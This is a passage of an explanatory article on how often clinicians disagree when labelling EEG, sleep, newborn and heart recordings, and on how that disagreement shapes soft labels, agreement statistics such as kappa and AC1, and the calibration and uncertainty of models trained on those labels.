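# Expert disagreement in labelled medical recordings and its effect on model uncertainty

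## What is a label on a medical recording, and how is agreement measured?

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a recording of the brain's electrical activity, usually from electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists use it to diagnose epilepsy, to watch for seizures in intensive care and, together with other signals, to follow the stages of sleep. Computer models trained on recordings that clinicians have labelled can now do part of this reading, but different clinicians often give the same stretch of recording different labels. Their disagreement affects the training data, the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and the tests researchers use to evaluate it. Recordings of sleep, newborn babies and the heart have the same problem.

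### What readers look for

An EEG appears on screen as a stack of wavy lines, one for each channel, with time running from left to right. Each line shows the voltage either between two neighbouring electrodes or between one electrode and the average of them all. The signal comes from large groups of nerve cells in the cortex acting together. A discharge usually has to involve 10 to 20 square centimetres of cortex to be visible, though 2 to 4 is sometimes enough, according to the teaching review *Seminar in Epileptology* (Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues, 2025). When a healthy adult rests with eyes closed, a smooth rhythm of 8 to 12 waves a second (Hz) appears over the back of the head, and it fades when the eyes open. Readers judge everything else in the recording against this kind of background activity.

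In patients with suspected epilepsy, EEG readers look mainly for epileptiform discharges, brief sharp waves that occur between seizures and suggest that the patient is prone to having them. The International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology lists six criteria for identifying these discharges. The wave is pointed, differs in duration from the waves around it, rises and falls with different steepness, is followed by a slow wave, disrupts the background, and has a spread over the scalp consistent with a source inside the brain. Readers judge most of these criteria by eye, and the usual advice, which Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues repeat, is to require at least four of the six.

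Seizures have a more numerical definition. *American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's Standardized Critical Care EEG Terminology* (Hirsch, Fong and colleagues, 2021) defines a seizure on the EEG as a pattern that lasts at least 10 seconds and either consists of discharges faster than 2.5 per second or clearly evolves. An evolving pattern changes at least twice in sequence, in frequency, shape or location. The 10-second minimum is a convention, which the committee kept after splitting almost evenly over whether to drop it.

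Seizure-like patterns fall between isolated discharges and seizures. They include periodic discharges, which recur at nearly regular intervals, and rhythmic delta activity, which consists of slow waves of 4 Hz or less. Either kind can be lateralized (roughly, on one side of the head) or generalized (on both), which gives four patterns. *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023) groups these four with seizures as the "ictal-interictal-injury continuum", where "ictal" means "during a seizure". Hirsch and colleagues use the similar name "ictal-interictal continuum" for a narrower group with extra features. A pattern with 25 periodic discharges in ten seconds still belongs to this narrower group, but one more discharge in that time would make it a seizure.

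Sleep scorers go through a night's recording in 30-second steps, called epochs, and label each one as wakefulness, REM sleep (the stage with rapid eye movements) or one of three stages of non-REM sleep, N1, N2 and N3. An epoch counts as N3, or deep sleep, if large, slow waves fill at least a fifth of it, or six seconds.

### From a recording to a label

The EEGs that Jing, Ge and colleagues collected ran for a median of 18 hours. A model needs examples of a fixed size, so researchers cut such recordings into short segments and give each segment one label. Here, each segment lasted 10 seconds and had 16 channels, each with 200 measurements a second, which makes 32,000 numbers for every label. The readers could label a segment as seizure, one of the four seizure-like patterns, or "other". The "other" label covered both clean segments with none of the five patterns and segments too noisy to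 classify.

Experts looked at only some of the labelled segments. The supplement to *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* (2023) describes how a program divided each EEG into periods during which the pattern stayed the same. Experts labelled the segment at the centre of a period, and the researchers copied that label to the other segments in that period. This increased the number of labelled segments from 9,129, each with votes from at least ten experts, to 71,982. The copied labels are useful for training but add no new expert opinions.

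The labelled unit can also be smaller or larger than a segment. Jing, Herlopian and colleagues (2020), in *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms*, asked eight experts whether each of 13,262 single waves was an epileptiform discharge. They then counted a whole EEG as positive for an expert who had said yes to at least one wave in it. Two experts can therefore agree about a patient's EEG while disagreeing about most of the waves in it, so an agreement figure means little unless we know which unit was labelled.

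### Vote share, majority label and soft label

Suppose ten experts label one segment. Six call it a seizure, three call it lateralized periodic discharges, and one says "other". The vote share of a class is the fraction of experts who chose it, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The majority label is the class with the most votes, in this case seizure, while the soft label lists the vote shares of all the classes, including zeros for those that got no votes.

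| | Seizure | Lateralized periodic discharges | Other | Each of the remaining three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Majority label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax of the votes | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

If *n*ₘ of *N* experts vote for class *m*, the soft label gives class *m* the value *n*ₘ / *N*. The majority label gives 1 to the class with the largest *n*ₘ and 0 to the rest. A segment that all ten experts called "seizure" therefore has the same majority label as one where four chose "seizure" and the other six split evenly between two other classes, because the winning class needs more votes than any other class, not more than half. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats labelling as a problem in voting theory, in which annotators are voters and a soft label is one possible outcome of the election.

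The last row of the table shows a second kind of soft label. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares several ways of building soft labels, including this one, which applies the softmax function to the raw vote counts. The function raises *e* to the power of each count, then divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives every class some probability, even one with no votes. But it also removes most of the disagreement. With ten voters, a lead of six votes to three becomes 94% against 5%. Below, "soft label" means the plain vote shares unless otherwise stated.

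A vote share is an estimate. If the ten experts are a random draw from a large pool in which 60% would say "seizure", the share among ten has a standard error of about 0.15, so another ten might well give five or eight votes for "seizure". Studies also base their labels on different numbers of votes. *GROND* (2026), a paper on automatically describing periodic and rhythmic patterns, drew its 12,425 segments from three sources. The label was the majority of at least ten votes in one source, the majority of four in another, and a single reader's opinion in the third.

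### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two readers give the same label. With more than two readers, it is the average over all pairs. The experts who labelled the segment above form 45 pairs. Fifteen pairs agree on "seizure" and three on periodic discharges, so 18 of 45 pairs, or 40%, agree, even though 60% of the experts chose "seizure".

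Percent agreement has a well-known weakness when the finding is rare. For example, two readers might each review 100 recordings and mark whether each one contains a seizure.

| | Reader B: seizure | Reader B: no seizure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: seizure | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reader A: no seizure | 2 | 94 | 96 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 96 of 100 recordings, but in 94 of those 96, neither reader saw a seizure. At least one reader saw a seizure in six recordings, and both did in only two of them. When either reader reports a seizure, there is a one in two chance that the other does too.

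Cohen's kappa is an attempt to correct for this. Write *a* for the observed agreement, and π_A and π_B for the shares of recordings that readers A and B call seizures. If the readers kept those shares but handed out their labels independently of each other, they would still agree at the rate

*e* = π_A π_B + (1 − π_A)(1 − π_B).

Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

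κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the example both shares are 0.04, so *e* = 0.0016 + 0.9216 = 0.9232, and κ = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. With more than two classes, the formula for kappa is the same, and *e* is the sum of the products of the two readers' shares for each class.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objected that kappa assumes too much luck. Readers do not guess at every recording; they guess at the hard ones. Gwet's alternative, AC1, therefore counts agreement as chance only where at least one reader is guessing, and treats a guess as the toss of a fair coin, which produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often readers guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of π_A and π_B.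 Half of that is the allowance for chance:

γ = 2π(1 − π), and AC1 = (*a* − γ) / (1 − γ).

For the 100 recordings, γ = 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768, and AC1 = (0.96 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768), or about 0.96. The other scale gives 0.48 for the same labels.

The reason is easier to see from the disagreement, *d* = 0.04. When both readers report the finding in the same proportion π of recordings, kappa is 1 − *d* / [2π(1 − π)]. The divisor is the disagreement expected between independent readers. It shrinks towards zero as the finding becomes rare, so each disputed recording lowers kappa more. For AC1 the divisor is 1 − 2π(1 − π), which grows towards 1. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) points out that γ, the supposed chance agreement in AC1, is the rate at which two independent readers would *disagree*. If agreement stays fixed and the finding becomes rarer,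 kappa falls and AC1 rises. The two are equal when half of the recordings are positive. If our two readers had agreed on 48 seizures and 48 negatives, with the same four disputes, both would be 0.92.

Supporters of kappa and supporters of AC1 each have an example that counts against the other measure. Gwet describes two raters who agree that 118 of 125 cases are positive and differ on the other seven. Agreement is 94%, but Scott's pi, which is closely related to kappa, is slightly below zero. Gwet considers this a paradox because he sees such raters as plainly reliable. But the raters never agreed on a negative, and the results don't show that they could tell positives from negatives. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 can be close to 1 even when the two sets of labels are unrelated. If two readers each labelled 4% of recordings as seizures at random, the expected kappa would be zero and the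 expected AC1 about 0.92. I think this is the more serious defect for a rare finding such as a seizure, because we want to know whether readers find the same seizures.

Prevalence affects both kappa and AC1 even when the readers' skill stays the same. Two readers who are each right 95% of the time, on seizures and non-seizures alike, and who err independently will agree on 90.5% of recordings however common seizures are. If half of the recordings contain a seizure, kappa and AC1 are both 0.81. If 4% do, kappa falls to 0.40 and AC1 rises to 0.89. The drop in kappa reflects real disagreement about which recordings contain seizures, because at 4% more than half of each reader's "seizure" labels are false alarms, and the other reader seldom repeats them.

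Kappa can still be high when a finding is rare. In *Using a standalone ear-EEG device for focal-onset seizure detection*, fewer than one in a thousand scalp EEG epochs contained a seizure, yet the reviewers reached a kappa of 0.92. With so few seizures, a kappa that high means they disagreed on only about one epoch in ten thousand.

Many papers describe the agreement score in words, using the scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary. On this scale, agreement between the readers of the 100 recordings is "moderate" by kappa but "almost perfect" by AC1, which is why Vach and Gerke oppose applying the scale to AC1.

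Jing, Herlopian and colleagues print Gwet's coefficient as "κ" and describe it in the vocabulary of Landis and Koch, so a hasty reader could mistake it for Cohen's. Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, report AC1 alongside 97% agreement on seizures and prolonged seizures, close to the 96% above. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, conclude that kappa values from different studies allow only broad comparisons, and suggest reporting more than one statistic. Publishing the full table of counts would be better still, since anyone can compute all three figures from it.

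### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

The models discussed here give each segment a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to 1. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the segments to which it gives a 70% probability of seizure are seizures. A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted probability, and a perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. Calibration defined this way assumes that someone can determine which segments are seizures, and leaves open what to compare the probabilities with when experts disagree. Calibration is also different from the ability to tell cases apart. If 4% of segments are seizures, a model that gives every segment a 4% probability of seizure is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which ones are seizures.

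Expected calibration error condenses the curve into one number. One sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |observed frequency in bin *b* − average stated probability in bin *b*|.

Suppose 1,000 predictions are split into two bins. The first holds 800 predictions that average 0.90 and come true 85% of the time. The second holds 200 that average 0.60 and come true 40% of the time. The calibration error is the average gap weighted by bin size, which is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. With several classes, researchers often compare only the top class's probability with how often that class is correct. The result depends on the choice of bins, and a large gap in a small bin hardly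 changes the average, even though rare patterns may well fall in such a bin.

Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much training data there is, because the input does not determine the label. If a thousand experts would split over a segment in the same proportions as the ten did, then 60%, 30% and 10% is the best prediction any model could make of the next expert's vote. A common measure of this uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the classes, where *p* is each class's share of the votes. It is 1.3 bits for this split, compared with 0 for a unanimous vote and 2.6 for an even spread over six classes. The uncertainty depends on the input as well as the patient, so ten more seconds of EEG or a video of the patient might remove it.

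Knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty that more training data could remove. A model trained on very few examples of a pattern has not learned its label, even if experts would all agree on it. One way to detect this is to train several models on the same task and compare their outputs. Suppose two models both give a segment a 50% probability of seizure, while two others give it 99% and 1%. Both pairs average 50%, so both have a predictive uncertainty, the total uncertainty in the averaged output, of 1 bit. In the first pair, both models rate the segment as ambiguous, so the whole bit counts as data uncertainty. In the second pair, each model's output has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from the difference between the two outputs and count as knowledge uncertainty. A single set of output probabilities cannot separate the two kinds. The "model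 uncertainty" that Jing, Ge and colleagues map is high wherever their model gives several patterns similar probabilities, so it is predictive uncertainty, which combines both kinds.

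## How often do clinicians disagree, with one another and with themselves?

Agreement between expert readers ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance, and it can vary almost as widely within a single study, depending on what the readers look for. *Unveiling variability*, a systematic review of visual EEG reading, covers 275 studies of 606 EEG features, but only 38 features appear in more than two papers. Seizures are the most studied feature, with 62 papers, and experienced readers looking at the raw EEG reach kappas of 0.62 to 0.88 on them.

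### Newborn babies

Experts agree well about seizures in newborns. In *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG*, Stevenson, Clancy and colleagues (2015) asked three experts to mark the start and end of every seizure in 4,066 hours of EEG from 70 babies, half of whom local readers had reported as having seizures. The three experts had trained in different countries, had no ties to the hospitals, and saw neither video nor clinical notes. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.83 when computed second by second. If one expert marked a second as seizure, another did so 83% of the time, and agreement was 99.6% for seconds without a seizure.

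The experts were more likely to disagree about seizures shorter than 30 seconds, and they also agreed less about babies who had few seizures. When seizures were counted instead of seconds, the experts averaged 1,978 agreements and 578 disagreements, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Excluding seizures shorter than 30 seconds raised the ratio to 5.3 to 1 but barely changed kappa, because short seizures contribute few seconds.

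All three experts found seizures in 33 babies and none found any in 28, which left nine babies in dispute. In seven of those nine, only one expert saw any seizures, and they totalled less than five minutes in recordings that typically ran for almost two days. When Stevenson and colleagues counted a baby as having seizures only if the total exceeded five minutes, kappa for the diagnosis rose from 0.83 to 0.94, though they chose this cut-off after seeing the results. A higher cut-off does not always help. At least one expert found more than 30 minutes of seizures within one hour, a common definition of status epilepticus, in 17 babies, but all three did in only 11.

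Agreement on the rest of a newborn's EEG is much more uneven. In *Interrater agreement in the interpretation of neonatal electroencephalography in hypoxic‐ischemic encephalopathy*, three pediatric neurophysiologists used the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's 2013 standard terms to read 60 EEGs from babies whose brains had been short of oxygen and blood around birth. Kappa was 0.93 for seizures and 0.70 for sorting the background activity into five classes, but only 0.41 for voltage, 0.35 for variability, 0.18 for symmetry between the two sides and below 0.20 for abnormal sharp waves. The readers and recordings were the same throughout, so the differences in kappa must come from the features themselves, including how common each one was.

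Raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance, can rank questions differently when one answer is much more common than the others. All three readers agreed on whether the EEG was normal in 47 of the 60 recordings, and on the background class in only 43. Yet kappa was lower for the normal-or-abnormal question, at 0.49 against 0.70. These figures imply that about five in six answers to that question fell in the same category, so readers would often agree by chance.

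### Critical-care EEG

Readers in intensive care use the society's terms for rhythmic and periodic patterns. An early test, *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of EEG Patterns in Critically Ill Adults*, used the version proposed in 2005. Readers reached moderate agreement on whether such a pattern was present and where it was, but only slight to fair agreement on other terms. The society then revised its terms several times. Readers who tested the 2012 version agreed almost perfectly on seizures and on the main terms, which give a pattern's location and type. For evolution, one of the two features that can make a 10-second pattern a seizure, agreement beyond chance was only 21%, probably in part because the samples were short.

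Results for finer descriptions and newer terms are mostly in the middle of the scale:

- *Automated Long-Term EEG Review* gives figures for 45 six-hour EEGs from 15 patients. The statistic is AC2, a form of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. It was 0.72 for a pattern's frequency, 0.65 for its location and 0.53 for its shape.
- For *Inter-rater agreement on the EEG terminology brief potentially ictal rhythmic discharges (B(I)RDs)*, 42 critical-care EEG specialists answered a questionnaire about one newer term. They named the pattern correctly 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44.
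- Two raters applied a set of criteria for status epilepticus without convulsions to 469 EEGs in *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus*. They differed on 107, and kappa was 0.55. In a third of the disputed EEGs, they differed over the criteria for rhythmic slow activity. Typically, one rater saw a rhythm that came and went where the other saw irregular slow waves.

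Larger panels have agreed no better. *Interrater reliability of expert electroencephalographers* (2023) found a kappa of 0.42 for seizures and seizure-like patterns, and *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* found an AC1 of 0.67.

Even basic features can be hard to see in a short EEG sample. *Inter-Rater Reliability of EEG-Based Encephalopathy Grading* (Tesh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2025) compared nine experts' readings of 32 15-second samples with the consensus of three experts. The nine recognised the resting rhythm over the back of the head in only half of the samples where the consensus had identified it.

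### Sleep stages

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 11 studies in their meta-analysis, *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring*. Overall kappa between scorers was 0.76. By stage, it was 0.70 for wakefulness, 0.69 for REM sleep, 0.57 for both N2 and N3, and 0.24 for N1, the lightest stage.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for any stage, which cannot happen within one set of recordings because overall kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for the separate stages. *Polysomnography in Transition*, a review that still relies on this meta-analysis, reports that seven of the studies provided the overall figure and four provided the figures for single stages. The very low result for N1 therefore comes from those four studies, in which agreement was probably lower for every stage.

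*Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023) compared how ten scorers from seven sleep centres scored the same 50 nights. Overall kappa was 0.71, with 0.86 for REM sleep and 0.41 for N1. Any two scorers agreed on 79% of epochs on average, but all ten agreed on only 48%. They were unanimous on just 141 of the roughly 3,300 epochs that had N1 as their majority label.

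The share of unanimous labels usually shrinks as a panel grows, so it means little without the number of readers. Agreement with the majority depends less on panel size, but it is higher than agreement between pairs of readers. Agreement with the majority averaged 86% for these ten scorers and was about 83% in *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013), where more than 2,500 people scored 1,800 epochs.

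Agreement depends heavily on the patients. In *Inter-rater disagreement in manual scoring of intensive care unit sleep data*, two experts applied the standard scoring rules to 20 recordings from intensive care (51,454 epochs). Their kappa was 0.36, half that of the ten scorers.

### Heart recordings

During labour, midwives and doctors follow the unborn baby's heart rate on a cardiotocograph, a continuous chart that also shows the mother's contractions. Six clinicians read 165 of these charts for *NICE 2017 intrapartum fetal CTG interpretation guidelines*. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for the baseline heart rate but only 0.19 for its variability, which is how much the rate fluctuates around the baseline. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, a review, cites a study with an even wider gap between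 the two, 0.75 against 0.01. In *Interobserver agreement* (Rovas, Minkauskiene and colleagues, 2025), six clinicians read 84 charts and agreed better on individual features than on the overall assessment.

Doctors reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) disagree too. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians gave the same initial interpretation for 222 of 310 ECGs (about 72%). Many of the disagreements involved changes in the part of the trace that follows each heartbeat's main spike. In *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device*, readers judged from the ECG alone whether a patient had a heart attack or a related emergency. Agreement between pairs of readers ranged from a kappa of 0.24 to 0.81, and the share of true cases that a reader caught ranged from 67% to 98%.

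### Reading the same EEG twice

Few researchers have asked experts to read the same recordings twice. In December 2025, Yuan, Katyal and colleagues presented *Intra-rater Reliability in EEG Interpretation by Experts*, for which 13 experts read 100 full-length EEGs twice, at least 60 days apart. The experts had 19 years of experience on average. They knew only each patient's age and sex, and did not know that the second set of EEGs was the same as the first. Twenty of the EEGs were normal, and the other 80 were split equally among four kinds of abnormality, which were either focal (in one area) or generalized, and either epileptiform or not.

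| Abnormality | Same answer both times | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized epileptiform | 96% | 0.88 |
| Focal epileptiform | 90% | 0.69 |
| Focal non-epileptiform | 88% | 0.63 |
| Generalized non-epileptiform | 87% | 0.59 |

The kappas are rough conversions that assume experts reported each abnormality in 20 of the 100 EEGs on both occasions. An expert who picked 20 at random each time would give the same answer for about 68 EEGs, so 87% agreement is less impressive than it looks. On the same assumption, an expert who saw focal epileptiform activity in 20 EEGs the first time would no longer see it in about five of them the second time, which could change a patient's diagnosis.

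Confidence was a poor guide to consistency for epileptiform findings. Experts who felt more confident about identifying focal epileptiform abnormalities agreed with themselves less on whether these were present, but this correlation comes from only 13 people and needs repeating. The experts also rated their confidence in each answer. Confident answers were more likely to stay the same for non-epileptiform abnormalities, but Yuan and colleagues saw no such link for epileptiform ones. A confidence rating therefore cannot replace a second reading for epileptiform abnormalities.

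Self-agreement also limits how well different readers can agree. Suppose reader A calls a certain EEG abnormal with probability *p* on any given day, and reader B does so with probability *q*. If A reads it twice without remembering the first answer, the two answers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and the same formula with *q* applies to B. The two readers agree with each other with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The average of their self-agreement rates exceeds this by (*p* − *q*)².

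For example, if *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, self-agreement averages 66% and the readers agree with each other 50% of the time. Of the 50 points of disagreement between them, 16 come from a lasting difference between A and B, and the other 34 would remain even if the two were interchangeable. Self-agreement on focal epileptiform findings is 90%, so experts of this kind should disagree with one another on at least 10% of EEGs.

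In another experiment, nine experts judged 200 possible epileptiform discharges twice, at least 30 days apart. Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts*, found that eight of the nine had at least substantial agreement with themselves, while the ninth was among the most experienced. In the second round, the experts also had to record which of the six standard criteria each wave met, so the two rounds were not identical. *Noise in the diagnosis of epilepsy by experts* applies the repeat design to whole diagnoses, with 20 epileptologists and 50 written cases.

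### Why some studies report near-perfect agreement

Agreement in some recent studies looks surprisingly high. Cui, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery*, had two neurophysiologists independently classify 64 EEGs from children who underwent an operation to disconnect one half of the brain. Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for background activity and for the presence of epileptiform discharges, and 1.00 for the type of seizure pattern. Choi, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93 for three scorers who staged the sleep of 30 patients, and 0.87 even for stage N1.

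How much experts agree depends a good deal on which cases they are shown. Half of the waves in the 200-wave experiment came from patients whose diagnosis doctors had confirmed by recording their attacks on video and EEG. The other half came from an earlier study in which experts had voted on each wave. Yuan and colleagues picked equal numbers of these from five bands of vote share, from 0–20% up to 80–100%. The same nine experts reached substantial agreement on the waves from patients with confirmed diagnoses but only fair agreement on the others.

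The choice of waves nearly guaranteed that second result. If a share *v* of experts call a wave epileptiform, two experts from the same pool agree on it with probability *v*² + (1 − *v*)². Averaged over the midpoints of the five bands, this comes to 66%. Half of all votes would be positive, so kappa and AC1 would both be 0.32, which counts as "fair" (0.21 to 0.40). The two halves also differed in that the voted-on waves came from older patients and were often part of a rhythmic or periodic pattern. Still, a test filled with disputed cases is likely to show poor agreement, however good the readers are.

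The surgery study covered an unusually uniform group of only 16 children, who all had the same kind of operation and four EEGs each. At a kappa of 0.89, the two readers disagreed about the presence of discharges in at most about four EEGs. Four recordings of one child are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval of 0.77 to 1.00. We can conclude that this pair read this group consistently, but we learn little about how two neurologists from different hospitals would read a mixed set of patients. In the sleep study, agreement was lower for harder patients. Kappa fell to 0.86 for severe sleep apnoea, which repeatedly interrupts sleep, and to 0.79 for one pair of scorers.

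Shared training probably helps as well, though the evidence is less direct. The three scorers in Choi and colleagues' study each had at least ten years of experience and reviewed the scoring manual together before they began. Among the ten scorers in the multicentre study, the three pairs who worked at the same centre had the three highest kappas, from 0.78 to 0.85, while the lowest for any pair was 0.58. All ten were told to follow the same written rules, so local habits seem to affect agreement too. In *Expert accuracy and inter-rater agreement of “must-know” EEG findings*, agreement within a country ranged from 0.84 in the United States to 0.50 in India. But accuracy was also higher in the United States (92%) than in India (72%), so the difference in agreement may reflect how well readers knew the findings more than how similarly they had trained.

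Readers often agree better on whole recordings than on single waves, but not always. In the newborn study, kappa was 0.83 both for individual seconds and for whole babies. Long seizures help explain the high figure for seconds, because two experts who both mark the same ten-minute seizure agree on 600 individual seconds.

The choice of agreement statistic can reverse a comparison. The technologists in Beuchat and colleagues' study reported seizures in 37 of 1,528 routine EEGs and the neurophysiologists in 33, but only 13 EEGs appeared in both counts. AC1 was 0.97, but Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same counts, is 0.36. For epileptiform discharges, AC1 was 0.63 and kappa is 0.47. The two groups therefore agreed far better on seizures than on discharges according to AC1, but less well according to kappa.

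Kappa was 0.83 for the three experts who marked seizures in the newborns' recordings and 0.36 for the technologists and neurophysiologists who read the routine EEGs. Rarity explains little of this gap, because seizures took up about 2.4% of the babies' recording time and readers reported them in about 2.3% of the routine EEGs. AC1 would be 0.99 for the newborns and 0.97 for the routine EEGs, so it would barely reflect that the three experts mostly marked the same seizures while the technologists and neurophysiologists mostly did not.

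Case selection is the best supported of these explanations, because the readers, the task and the statistic stayed the same in the experiment with 200 waves. The table below is not a ranking, since the statistics and the patients differ.

| Task | Readers and recordings | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures in newborns, by the second | 3 experts, 70 babies | Fleiss' kappa | 0.83 |
| Seizures in newborns, by recording | 3 neurophysiologists, 60 EEGs | Kappa | 0.93 |
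| Background in newborns, five classes | The same 3 readers and 60 EEGs | Kappa | 0.70 |
| Background in newborns, symmetry | The same 3 readers and 60 EEGs | Kappa | 0.18 |
| Status epilepticus without convulsions | 2 raters, 469 EEGs | Kappa | 0.55 |
| Naming brief rhythmic discharges | 42 specialists, questionnaire | Gwet's kappa | 0.44 |
| Single possible epileptiform discharges | 9 experts, 200 samples | AC1 | 0.48 |
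| Seizures in routine EEGs | 8 technologists and 5 neurophysiologists, 1,528 EEGs | AC1; Cohen's kappa | 0.97; 0.36 |
| EEG after brain surgery | 2 neurophysiologists, 64 EEGs from 16 children | Cohen's kappa | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Sleep stages, meta-analysis | 11 studies | Cohen's kappa | 0.76 |
| Sleep stages, seven centres | 10 scorers, 50 nights | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 |
| Sleep stages, after joint training | 3 scorers, 30 nights | Fleiss' kappa | 0.93 |
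| Sleep stages in intensive care | 2 experts, 20 recordings | Cohen's kappa | 0.36 |
| Fetal heart rate: baseline; variability | 6 clinicians, 165 charts | Kappa | 0.68; 0.19 |
| ECGs of schoolchildren | 3 physicians, 310 ECGs | All three agree | 71% |
| Same expert, same EEG, two readings | 13 experts, 100 EEGs | Percent agreement | 87% to 96% |

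## How do the recording and the patient give rise to disagreement?

Experts disagree about some EEGs because muscle activity obscures part of the evidence, the electrodes miss it, or the excerpt is too short to include it. They disagree about others even though the recording is clean, because the patient's brain activity is unusual or falls between two named patterns. A better recording helps only in the first case. In both cases, disagreement also arises because some experts need more evidence than others before they name a pattern.

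### Evidence lost in the recording

EEG signals at the scalp usually measure tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt), and the muscles of the forehead, jaw and neck can easily produce more. Tense muscles add fast, jagged activity that can hide a sharp wave or look like one. The eyes carry an electrical charge, so each blink produces a large, slow wave over the front of the head. An electrode with a loose contact can produce sudden spikes. Readers usually recognise these spikes because they don't appear at neighbouring electrodes, but this check fails if the neighbours are noisy or absent. *Automated Video-EEG Analysis in Epilepsy Studies* (Zuev, Salmagambetova and colleagues, 2025) points out that video helps to distinguish discharges from blinks and limb movements.

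In *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity*, Kulick-Soper, Shinohara and colleagues (2022) tested how removing muscle artefact affects the detection of epileptiform discharges. They used EEGs from 30 intensive-care patients. Doctors had given these patients a drug that temporarily paralysed their muscles so that the EEG could be read. Most had suffered a cardiac arrest, and 28 had sudden jerks that might have been epileptic. Four epileptologists looked for discharges in up to four hours of EEG from before the drug took effect, first as recorded and then with artefacts filtered out by software. They also read the EEG from the hours after the drug, without knowing which recordings came from the same patient.

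| Fleiss' kappa for discharges | As recorded | After software cleaning | After paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 patients | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 15 with strong muscle artefact | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 15 with mainly jerks | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.40 |

The software worked as well as the drug against continuous muscle activity but had no effect on jerks, which produce brief, tall deflections. The published figures imply that two readers disagreed about 38% of patients before paralysis and 24% after it, a drop of roughly a third. Some of this drop could have another cause, because the recordings come from different hours and discharges may have started or stopped in between.

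Readers can agree even when a recording lacks the evidence they need. In three of the 15 EEGs with strong muscle artefact, all four readers changed their answer after the patient was paralysed, which suppresses muscle activity. A unanimous label on a noisy segment may therefore reflect noise that misled every reader in the same way.

Too few electrodes can have a similar effect, but this effect is hard to isolate because a quick EEG also differs from a full one in other ways. In the first phase of *Diagnostic Value of Electroencephalography with Ten Electrodes in Critically Ill Patients*, some readers worked alone on four hours of ten-electrode EEG. Others had more than 18 hours of full EEG, video, a short medical history and the opinions of colleagues. When the two groups disagreed, the ten electrodes might have missed a pattern (a "detection problem"), or both groups might have seen it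 and named it differently (a "classification problem"). The researchers had to add a second phase, with equal information for both groups, to find out which.

### Display and context

Readers can also miss evidence in the stored data because of the montage, which is the choice of which voltages to subtract from one another before drawing the lines on the screen. If a discharge reaches 100 microvolts at one electrode and 90 at its neighbour, a channel that shows the difference between them contains a wave of only 10 microvolts. A channel that compares the first electrode with a distant, quiet one shows all 100. Comparing neighbours makes it easier to locate a small discharge but can almost erase a widespread one, so readers normally switch between montages, which they cannot do with a screenshot.

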